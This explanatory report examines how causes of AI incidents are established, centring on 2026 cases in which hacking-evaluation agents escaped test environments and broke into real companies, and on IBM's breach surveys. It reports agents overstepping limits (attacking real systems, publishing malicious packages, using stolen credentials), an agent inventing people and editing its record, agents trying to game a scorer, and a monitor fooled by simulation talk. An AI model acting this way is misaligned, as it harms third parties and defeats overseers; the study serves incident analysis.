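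In a final experiment, the researchers took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, stopped each at the first harmful step, and reran the model from there with one change at a time, such as removing the pressure in the user's request, repeating a rule or showing a warning. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions and more than one in 62 of those. In the other 90 they found none, often because the model had seen the hazard and acted anyway. The session counts for each cause add up to 207, or 175 percent of the 118 sessions with a cause, because a session with several causes is counted under each.

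## Causes as reported by the companies that ran the system

The researchers who tried to reconstruct the Kiro outage had to guess at what led up to the deletion, because only Amazon has the logs. In many AI incidents, only the company whose system did the damage has a full record. This was the case in 2026, when AI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into outside organizations' systems. The companies that ran the tests published their own explanations. Anthropic published three in six weeks, and its explanation changed during that time.

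### Anthropic's first explanation

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure what the model can do. The main protection for everyone else is then the tests' isolation from the internet.

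On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs:

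- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
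- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

All three incidents happened in or through test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for evaluations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is a fault in how the model is disposed to act, rather than in the software and procedures around it. Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real companies by mistake, since they had written in their reasoning that the systems they reached were simulated. That was arguably a fair conclusion for a model that had just read that it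 had no internet access.

Anthropic also named other missing safeguards that could have helped: checking every path to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time, and stating in the prompts which systems were off limits. It declined to divide the blame and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular was conducting its own investigation at the time, so "misunderstanding" is only Anthropic's description of what happened.

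### The fourth incident and the September reassessment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that the test setup contributed. It now asks evaluation partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If a statement of fact is false, it gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as fake.

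In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company had found a set that its first search had missed. In one transcript, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine. This incident therefore involved two misconfigurations. A closed connection would have prevented it, and a working way to end the task might have as well.

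Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, and that Anthropic should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only 1 percent of its actions.

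In July, Anthropic stressed that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When Anthropic later reran that model from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts, so its good behavior in the original run may have been luck.

Even so, Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and some of the press kept to that simpler explanation. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traced all four incidents to "the same root cause", the misconfiguration, although it also mentioned the flawed reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gave the same cause and added that it was "not a model deciding to break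 out". Anyone who codes causes from news stories could easily miss that the company had changed its mind.

### Who acted and why

Anthropic changed its explanation of why the attacks happened, but never its account of which models had attacked which companies. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI agents that broke their rules, rates confidence that an autonomous agent carried out the actions separately from confidence in the stated reason. It rates a reason as high-confidence only if a controlled comparison or an independent source supports it. Confidence in who acted is high for 13 of the 16 entries in its table of the 2026 record, but confidence in the reason is high for only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

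The Hugging Face break-in shows why the two can come apart. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later, and who did it has not been in dispute since. The reason still is, as Lemieux and Abouzeid report:

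- Hugging Face's forensic work suggests that the agents had inferred that the solutions to their test were stored there, and tried to cheat.
- METR, which read the agents' transcripts independently, found that they joined most often out of curiosity about the program that scored the test, which they hoped to trick.
- OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer. They had written that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, which it did not do.

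Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI needed to make those inaccessible. If they had misunderstood the scorer, explaining it in a sentence might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI also acknowledged failures that do not depend on any of the three explanations. One of its teams had noticed problems in late May but did not get an adequate response, and the evaluation ran without the safeguards that protect customers.

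### Whether misconfiguration is enough to explain the attacks

At Anthropic, the open internet connection was a necessary cause, since a model needs internet access to break into a company online. If the connection had also been sufficient, changing the model or its instructions would have made no difference.

Anthropic's own experiments show that both matter. Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from the point where it first found the real company, making small changes to the text in front of it. Without changes, the model acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate at 67 percent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The connection was open in every version, so a clear statement of what was off limits would have been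 an effective safeguard for Opus 4.7, and its absence can reasonably be called a cause.

Instructions worked less well on Mythos 5. A reminder of the limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when given three steps earlier. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that the exact rates depend on how it built the simulation, and that a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct in this case. But the setup alone does not easily explain the large difference between models.

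The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided a more direct comparison in late July. It ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations with internet access deliberately turned on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, 10 of the runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions between them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the real maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. The agent edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it, and the maintainer refused the code.

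| | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Misconfigured | Bypassed | Left off deliberately |
| Who has investigated | Anthropic, with a METR investigation agreed | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR | The Institute |
| Confidence in who acted | High | High | High |
| Confidence in why | Medium (revised) | Medium (contested) | Medium ("mixed picture") |

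*The ratings are those of Lemieux and Abouzeid.*

The Institute's test had no isolation, so misconfigured isolation cannot explain what happened. The internet connection alone does not explain it either, since 112 runs had the same connection and no unsanctioned actions. The Institute did find that some agents had misconfigured prompts, which left them no permitted way to complete the task. It concluded that this did not fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct prompts did the same things. It also noted that it had not told the agent in the most serious case to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people.

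In the three cases, the harm seems to have reached outsiders because isolation failed, while the attacks themselves seem to have resulted from some combination of the model and its instructions. Fixing the isolation may be enough for a laboratory that tests hacking skills, but it doesn't help a company whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the main incidents. This was a relatively easy test, because the filters reacted to the exercise's instructions and would have ended the session near the start. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each incident. A second safeguard, which checks each action Claude Code takes when it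 works without step-by-step approval, would have stopped two of the three incidents.

### Why 3 in 141,006 and 10 in 122 are not comparable

Anthropic's first count comes to about 0.002 percent and the Institute's to about 8 percent. The two figures differ in almost everything that affects a rate, so the gap between them doesn't show that the Institute's test was nearly 4,000 times as dangerous.

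Anthropic counted 3 incidents, while the Institute counted 10 runs. Anthropic's 3 incidents involved 6 runs, and the fourth incident raised that to 7. Anthropic counted cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, while the Institute counted any unsanctioned action. Most of the runs the Institute flagged did no harm, so many would be near misses under a definition that requires harm.

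The denominators differ even more. All 122 of the Institute's runs had internet access. Claude could have obtained access in all of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, but presumably did so in far fewer. The 481 million transcripts in the later search included many that had nothing to do with hacking. Dividing the four incidents by that total would give Anthropic an incident rate about 2,500 times lower than in July, even though the company had just found another break-in.

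The models and tasks also differed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the Institute's test, over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, over 35 runs. These figures do not give the share of each model's runs that went wrong, because one run can contain several actions. A fair comparison would need the same model and tasks, the same definition of a bad outcome, and a count of the runs in which the model could actually reach the internet.

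### The evidence an investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need in order to explain an incident. They look for causes in the agent's design and training, in the circumstances of its use, and in errors it made while handling the task. Testing these possibilities takes several kinds of record, most of which outsiders never see:

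| Evidence | What it helps establish | In Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, with times | What the agent read and did, and in what order | Seven runs broke into outside systems |
| Prompts and system configuration | What the agent could reach, and what its operators had told it | The internet was open, the prompts denied this, and they set no limits on where to look |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether anyone can rerun the same agent | Four models, one of them an early version of Opus 4.6 |
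| Records of training and later changes | Whether a change to the model introduced the fault | Anthropic found no single root cause |
| Tool records | Which permissions and credentials the agent had, and what it changed | The affected organizations probably hold part of this record |
| Reasoning traces | What the model wrote before it acted | Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation |

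EchoLeak was a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instruction from a real request, or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. Microsoft would need the logs and reasoning traces to find out, and outsiders would need them to judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right problem.

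Some of this evidence also disappears. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer when something needs investigating. Anthropic could examine a January run in August because it had kept the transcript of its own test. A business that discovers a theft eight months later may find that the records no longer exist.

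A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works through a task. Traces are the easiest evidence in the table to over-interpret, because they can look like a model's explanation of why it acted. Opus 4.7's trace plainly called the target a real website, which is useful evidence of what information the model had taken in. It is weaker evidence of why the model acted, since the written reasoning does not always match the process that produces the action. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat traces as a model's account of its conduct rather than as reports of its motive.

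Anthropic ran into several versions of this problem. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when told that the answer would be private. A monitoring program flagged about 50 percent of the model's actions when given the actions alone, but about 1 percent when also given the model's reasoning, because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning made the actions seem permitted.

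Training can make traces less reliable too. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally used the models' reasoning as training material in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An outside investigator with only the transcripts could not tell that this had happened.

The rerun experiments are better evidence of cause than the model's trace because they don't rely on the model's own account. If a notice about permission stops the attack and evidence that the company is real does not, the missing permission mattered more, whatever reason appears in the trace. The evidence is still limited because Anthropic started most of the reruns partway through a transcript that already contained bad behavior, and often used another model to judge the results.

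### The case for trusting a company's account

The company can run experiments that nobody else can, because it has the original model, the transcripts and the staff who built the tests. It can also look inside the model for signs that its stated beliefs differ from its internal state. Anthropic did this and found only weak hints of a difference. Without the company, there may be no account of the incident. Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations in its July report, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

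Anthropic was also candid in some respects. It searched before anyone accused it, published the Mythos 5 transcript, and replaced its flattering July explanation with a less flattering one when it could have left the original alone.

But the July version was also convenient for Anthropic. It attributed the incidents mainly to a setting, which is easy to fix, and to a test environment that another company had built. It also contrasted Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's and ended by reporting that the newest model behaved best. Anthropic sells access to its models, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the company was about to offer its shares to the public. Anthropic attributes the error to haste, which is enough to explain it, but self-interest favored the same error. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the best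 information about their own incidents and poor incentives to share what they find.

A company can also have an incentive to present an incident as serious. Anthropic wants an industry-wide agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI and cites the difficulty of assessing its models as one reason. The harsher September account supports that argument. The most reliable parts of a company's report are therefore those that an outsider could check, such as a published transcript, or that go against the company's interest. Statements about what the model believed are among the least reliable.

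### What outside reviewers can add

METR's review of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example of an outsider checking a developer's explanation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. METR disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' reasons, which suggests that it was not just repeating OpenAI's account. The review did not settle the question, because even a reviewer without a conflict of interest has to infer motive from the same transcripts.

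METR depends on AI companies in other ways. It is funded by donations, but NDTV notes that the companies it works with give it access to their models and free use of them. It also has to accept their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto the review, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Wider access may leave reviewers better informed but readers less able to check their conclusions.

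Reviewers sometimes disagree with the companies they review under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents is a separate project. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, in which METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This should let METR check the September account against material that Anthropic did not select for publication.

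Records that the developer does not control offer a different kind of check. Hugging Face could reconstruct part of the attack from its own systems. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched a web-scanning service's public records for similar activity by AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce's findings moved the date of the earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March.

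## What vendor surveys measure

Few companies publish reports like Anthropic's after an AI security incident. Survey researchers can interview hundreds of these companies in confidence, and the best-known figure on missing AI safeguards comes from such interviews. IBM reported in 2026 that 92 percent of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, compared with 97 percent the year before.

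Both percentages describe only organizations that had an AI-related breach. To judge whether missing controls contributed to those breaches, we also need to know what share of other organizations lacked the same controls. Depending on which reasonable assumption we make about that share, missing controls account for about 80 percent of the 2026 breaches or for none of them.

### Whom Ponemon interviewed

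For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, held 3,470 interviews at 600 organizations in 16 countries and regions. All 600 had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees knew about the breach and included executives, heads of finance and security staff. IBM sponsors the work, analyzes the answers and publishes the results. Ponemon collects nothing that identifies an organization, which may make people franker but prevents anyone outside the study from comparing their answers with the organization's logs or settings.

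Ponemon repeated the exercise for the 2026 edition with 3,558 interviews at 602 organizations, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). IBM publishes percentages, which convert to roughly these numbers:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations in the study, all with a data breach | 600 | 602 |
| Had an AI-related breach | 78 (13%) | 126 (21%) |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 76 (97%) | 116 (92%) |
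| Of those, had proper AI access controls | 2 | 10 |

IBM uses "AI-related breach" to mean an attack on an AI model or application. An agent that deletes a customer's database without any attacker probably doesn't count, although most of the incidents that Wang and colleagues found to have harmed real users were of that kind. The event must also be a data breach, which IBM defines as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk. Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches, and those included in the 2025 study ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

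Ponemon recruited the organizations by judgment rather than at random, and IBM warns that margins of error, which assume random sampling, don't apply because the sampling "methods weren't scientific". If the samples had been random, chance could explain the fall from 97 to 92 percent but not the rise from 13 to 21 percent. Because they weren't, either change could reflect who took part. Each edition uses a different set of organizations, matched to the previous set on characteristics such as industry, head count and size of breach. IBM's examples of these characteristics don't include how much AI an organization uses, and a sample of organizations that use more AI would have more AI-related breaches even if nothing else had changed.

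Ponemon also didn't test for nonresponse bias, which arises when organizations that decline to take part differ from those that accept. IBM calls the sample "representative", yet states on the same page that it probably leans toward organizations with mature privacy and security programs. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the 92 percent figure. Mature organizations are more likely to have access controls, so a lack of them could be more common elsewhere. Mature organizations may also notice more attacks on their AI systems and apply a stricter standard for what counts as proper access controls.

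The sample quickly gets small when it is divided by country. IBM (2026) says in a regional press release that only 34 of the organizations were in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If 21 percent of those had an AI-related breach, that is seven organizations.

### What "proper" means

The people Ponemon interviewed decided whether their own organization's controls had been proper. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a web summary of that year's study, makes this fairly clear by stating that affected organizations "say they lacked" proper controls. The full 2025 report never defines "proper." If six people at one company disagreed about whether its controls were proper, someone had to combine their answers into one.

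The 2026 report is more specific, but its readers have interpreted it differently. Emerging Europe writes that proper controls "include" role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The original version of that article, ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), uses "meaning" instead of "include" and specifies that the two controls must be on the models themselves. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) describes the 92 percent as companies that hadn't put role-based access "or" multifactor authentication around their AI. A company with role-based access but no multifactor authentication therefore lacks proper controls on ComplexDiscovery's reading and has some on Kiteworks' reading. On Emerging Europe's reading, it may also fail further requirements.

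IBM also applies the 97 percent to organizations in most places but to breaches in the executive summary, which says that 97 percent of them "involved AI systems that lacked proper access controls". A bank might protect its customer chatbot properly but leave a forecasting tool in another department open to all its staff. If someone then attacks the chatbot, the breached organization lacked proper controls on some of its AI, but the attacked system had them. The percentage can't show how often that happens, and only the executive summary's claim about systems comes close to a claim about cause.

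The wording tends to get stronger as people repeat the figure. The headline of IBM's press release (2025) refers to organizations lacking "proper" controls, but the body reports that 97 percent did not have AI access controls in place. Joos also words the 2026 figure in two ways, writing in one sentence that the companies lacked access controls and two sentences later that their controls were inadequate. Lacking controls means that a safeguard is missing, while inadequate controls exist but are misconfigured or ineffective.

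### The missing base rate

The percentage of victims that have some feature means very little without the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has it. For example, if 92 percent of the burgled houses on a street have no alarm, alarms may be a good deterrent, but the burgled houses are just typical if 92 percent of all the houses on the street have no alarm.

IBM reports that 40 percent of the 602 organizations in its 2026 study, or 241, used access controls on AI models and data. If these are the same controls that 92 percent of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked, then 10 of the 241 organizations with the controls had such a breach (4 percent), compared with 116 of the 361 without them (32 percent). An organization without the controls would have been almost eight times as likely to have had an AI-related breach.

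Epidemiologists convert a comparison like this into an attributable share, the proportion of all cases that would disappear if removing the exposure removed the extra risk:

attributable share = (share of cases exposed) × (1 − 1/risk ratio)

Exposed organizations are those that lack the controls, and the risk ratio is their breach rate divided by the rate among organizations that have them. The second bracket gives the share of the exposed group's risk that exceeds the protected group's risk. With a ratio of 7.7, about 87 percent of the breaches among exposed organizations are in excess of what the protected group's rate would produce. Exposed organizations account for 92 percent of all AI-related breaches, so the excess is about 80 percent of the total (0.92 × 0.87 ≈ 0.80). Counting breaches gives the same result. If all 602 organizations had the 4 percent rate, there would have been about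 25 AI-related breaches instead of 126, or about 80 percent fewer.

The 40 percent comes from a differently worded question, however. It covers organizations that use access controls, or in the phrase of Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), use them "at all". The 92 percent covers organizations without *proper* ones. Some of the 40 percent presumably have controls that fall short of proper, so the right base rate is probably lower, and the result depends heavily on how much lower:

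| Share of all 602 with proper controls | AI-related breaches without them | AI-related breaches with them | Risk ratio | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 116 of 361 (32%) | 10 of 241 (4%) | 7.7 | About 80% |
| 20% | 116 of 482 (24%) | 10 of 120 (8%) | 2.9 | About 60% |
| 8% | 116 of 554 (21%) | 10 of 48 (21%) | 1.0 | 0% |

The formula for the last column simplifies to 1 − (share of affected organizations with the controls) ÷ (share of all organizations with the controls), so the three results are 1 − 8/40, 1 − 8/20 and 1 − 8/8. The 8 percent is IBM's figure, but IBM doesn't publish the share of all organizations with the controls. If that share were below 8 percent, organizations with proper controls would have had AI-related breaches at a higher rate than the rest.

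The calculation also depends on the ten organizations that described their controls as proper. If five more of the 126 had done so, IBM would have reported that 88 percent lacked proper controls instead of 92. Most readers would take that as the same finding, but the attributable share in the first row would fall from 80 percent to 70. In 2025 the corresponding group was two organizations, so one different answer would have changed its size by half.

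IBM nevertheless concluded in 2025 that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". The 97 percent figure doesn't establish this, though it may well be true. Ponemon could easily clarify much of this by publishing how the 126 affected organizations answered the question behind the 40 percent figure, so that both halves of the comparison would use the same wording.

### Reasons to distrust the 80 percent

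Even with a matching question, the attributable share would be causal only if organizations with and without the controls were otherwise alike, and they aren't. A company that sets up role-based access for its AI systems probably also keeps its software up to date, trains its staff and watches its logs, and any of these could explain a lower breach rate. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. IBM acknowledges that it left organizational characteristics out of the analysis and can't tell how much they would explain.

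Some confounding instead makes access controls look less useful than they are. A company with fifty AI systems has more to attack than a company with two, and more reason to have bought access controls. Including companies with no AI has the same effect, because they can't have an AI-related breach and would presumably answer that they have no access controls on AI. If 100 of the 602 were like that, leaving them out would raise the 80 percent to about 83.

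The comparison group is also unusual because every organization in it had some other kind of data breach. If good access control also prevents those breaches, organizations that have it will be rarer in Ponemon's sample than among companies in general, and the calculation will understate the effect of access control.

Hindsight is probably a bigger problem than any of these, because Ponemon asked people to judge their controls after an attack had succeeded. Suppose that access controls made no difference, so 40 percent of organizations had them, whether or not they were attacked. If four out of five of the affected organizations with controls decided after the attack that those controls couldn't have been proper, only 8 percent of affected organizations would report having proper controls (0.4 × 0.2). IBM would report that 92 percent lacked them, and the calculation would give an attributable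 share of 80 percent for a safeguard with no effect. Four out of five is a high proportion, and the true effect is unlikely to be zero, but a smaller shift would still inflate the result, and a survey conducted after the attack can't detect it. Asking for a dated document, such as the last access review before the breach, would help.

### Whether access control was the relevant safeguard

A company can lack access controls and suffer an attack that those controls would never have stopped. IBM's attack categories can be used to check how often this might happen. Organizations could choose more than one type of attack for the 2025 shares below. IBM doesn't match controls to attacks, so the last column is a judgment about each type of attack in general.

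| Type of incident | Share of affected organizations | What access control could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised apps, plug-ins and APIs (interfaces between programs) | 30% in 2025, 27% in 2026 | Limit what the component can reach. Login checks on staff do little, because the component already has valid access |
| Cloud misconfiguration | 27% in 2026 | A great deal, though the misconfiguration may itself be the access-control fault |
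| Model inversion | 24% in 2025 | Limit who can query the model. Little help if customers or the public may use it |
| Model evasion | 21% in 2025 | Very little |
| Prompt injection | 17% in 2025 | Limit the damage without stopping the injection |
| Data poisoning | 15% in 2025 | Keep outsiders from altering the company's own training data. No help with data from the open web |

In model evasion, an attacker manipulates an input so that the model produces the wrong output. A thief with stolen card numbers might adjust the size and timing of purchases until a bank's fraud detector scores them as normal. The thief doesn't need an account on the bank's AI system to do this. Strict access rules might stop the thief from stealing a copy of the detector to practice on, but they don't affect the purchases, which the detector has to process anyway. About 16 organizations in the 2025 study reported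 model evasion. At least 14 of them must have lacked proper access controls, because only two of the 78 affected organizations had them. Unless those 14 also suffered another kind of attack, their missing controls probably had little to do with what happened.

The right safeguard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, depends on where that material came from. A company that trains a model on its own customer records can protect them by restricting who may edit them. But if the training text comes from public websites, anyone who can edit those sites can edit the training data, so the company needs to check the data instead.

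Cloud misconfiguration has the opposite problem. When a storage folder of chat records is open to the internet, the open folder is both the incident and the missing access control. A finding that companies with this type of incident lacked proper controls is therefore true almost by definition.

IBM interprets the causes as mostly structural. Kiteworks quotes the 2026 report as concluding that the incidents indicated "governance failures — not model risk". The evidence is that compromised connections and cloud misconfigurations were the most common categories, at 27 percent each. If organizations could again choose several types, the two categories together cover between 27 percent of the affected organizations (if the same ones reported both) and 54 percent (if none did). On those numbers it is fair to say the causes were often structural, but "not model risk" is too strong, because many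 of the other incidents were attacks on models. Those attacks were also more expensive. According to Emerging Europe, breaches with model inversion cost $6.07 million on average and those with prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins.

IBM's press release (2026) calls the two 27 percent categories the most common "causes", while Emerging Europe treats them as types of incident. Emerging Europe's reading is safer, because "compromised plug-in" describes how an attacker got in but not whether the plug-in's maker, the customer who installed it or the customer's permissions should have prevented the attack.

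### Why surveys disagree about how common incidents are

Vendor surveys covering roughly the same period give very different figures for AI security incidents. Check Point, a security company, found that 54 percent of 1,042 respondents reported an incident and 24 percent could not tell whether they had had one. In a survey by Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, about one in five reported an incident. IBM's figures for attacks on AI models and applications are 13 and 21 percent.

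The choice of which events to count can by itself produce much of the spread, because IBM's study contains a spread nearly as wide. In 2025 IBM asked separately about shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Twenty percent of organizations had a security incident involving shadow AI, and 13 percent had an attack on approved AI. Some may have had both, so between 20 and 33 percent had at least one of the two. For 2026 the figures are 43 percent for shadow AI and 21 percent for approved AI, which makes the range 43 to 64 percent. Check Point's 54 percent falls inside it. A company could use the same answers from Ponemon's 602 organizations to publish 21 percent or a figure above 43 percent, depending on which events it counted.

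(Even the 43 percent has two descriptions. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it a share of security incidents, and Kiteworks a share of breached organizations. The range above assumes that Kiteworks is right.)

Cobalt's one in five and IBM's 21 percent are similar figures for different sets of incidents. Cobalt traces 44 percent of its confirmed incidents to shadow AI. If each affected company had one incident, excluding those leaves about 11 percent of companies, half of IBM's figure for comparable events. Cobalt's total also leaves out companies that suspect a leak but never prove it, which another survey might include.

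Respondents who don't know the answer are another source of disagreement. If the 24 percent who didn't know in Check Point's survey are separate from the 54 percent, the true share could be between 54 and 78 percent. Excluding them would give 71 percent. In IBM's 2025 study, 8 percent were unsure about attacks on their AI, so the 13 percent could be as high as 21, which is also the figure for the following year. Respondents whose systems keep no logs are the most likely to be unsure, so a company with poor monitoring can look safer in a survey than one that monitors its AI closely.

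IBM also distinguishes what it calls benchmark research, which counts organizations, from ordinary surveys, which count people. In a survey of people, one incident can be counted three times if three employees of the same company report it. All the organizations Ponemon studied had suffered a data breach, so the 21 percent can't be read as the share of all companies with an AI-related breach in a year.

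Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers within one study. IBM reports in one place that 63 percent of organizations have no AI governance policies, including those still writing one, and in another that 87 percent have no governance "policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". The chart beside the second figure shows that 32 percent regularly audit their models, which is surely a process to mitigate risk. If 87 percent had no such process, at most 13 percent could have audits, so either the figures come from different groups of organizations or respondents interpreted the questions differently.

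### Configuration scans and case files

Some companies measure safeguards by scanning systems instead of surveying people. Orca, which sells cloud security software, scans the settings of its customers' cloud accounts and publishes how often it finds unsafe ones. A scan records what a setting was on a given day, so the result doesn't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Scans also cover customers who have had no incident, so they could provide the base rate that IBM's study lacks.

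But a scan alone detects weaknesses without measuring harm. It can show that an administrator's account lacks multi-factor authentication, but not whether anyone has tried to break in. It covers only what the software can detect, so it would miss a clerk who approves every change without reading it, and it assesses each setting against a standard the vendor chose. Orca's customers have also all chosen to buy a security product, so they may not represent companies in general. Combining scans with incident data would require using the same definition of the control for both. For example, researchers could scan a group of companies in January and count their AI-related breaches over the following year. That design would also remove the hindsight problem.

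Verizon's yearly report draws on case files, which analysts code under VERIS, a scheme for recording the actions behind an incident. The analysts, rather than the victims, judge what went wrong, but they can use only what an investigation found. They see no companies without a breach, so the case files have no base rate either. VERIS and IBM's study also define failures differently. An organization that knowingly gave its AI broad access would lack proper controls in IBM's study but would not have made an error under VERIS.

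Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) summarizes much of Verizon's 2026 edition as attackers scaling up their use of AI while employees leak data through it. The first is the use of AI to attack ordinary systems, and the second is shadow AI. Neither can confirm or refute a figure about attacks on a company's own AI. Security Boulevard also recommends that companies govern AI the way they govern access to anything powerful, starting with a list of who uses which tools and with what data. That advice is sensible, but it comes from the commentator and is not a result from the case files.

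### Commercial interest

IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products, as Emerging Europe notes, and the study's results favor all of them. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the headline figures just above advice to adopt "dynamic, identity-based access controls". Large figures are also useful to buyers, since SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the study as the one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

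A sponsor can influence a survey's findings more through the choice of questions than by inventing data, and there is no sign that anyone invented data here. Respondents can report only the gaps they are asked about, and companies that sell access management ask about access. The 2025 study also covered some other safeguards. IBM's chart, which its caption ties to breaches involving an AI model, implies that 68 percent of the organizations had no regular model audits, 70 percent no thorough checks on training data, 77 percent no adversarial testing and 84 percent no AI security tools. Together with the 97 percent for access controls, these figures add up to 396 percent, or an average of about four gaps per organization. Any of the five gaps could have been the headline finding about what AI breaches have in common, but the figures don't show which repair would have prevented the most breaches.

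Vendors also tend to present the larger number. In 2025 IBM announced that 60 percent of AI-related incidents led to compromised data. The detailed results don't include that figure, but they show that 31 percent of the affected organizations had unauthorized access to sensitive data and 29 percent had a loss of data integrity, which add up to 60. Organizations could choose both, so if IBM added the two percentages, it counted some organizations twice.

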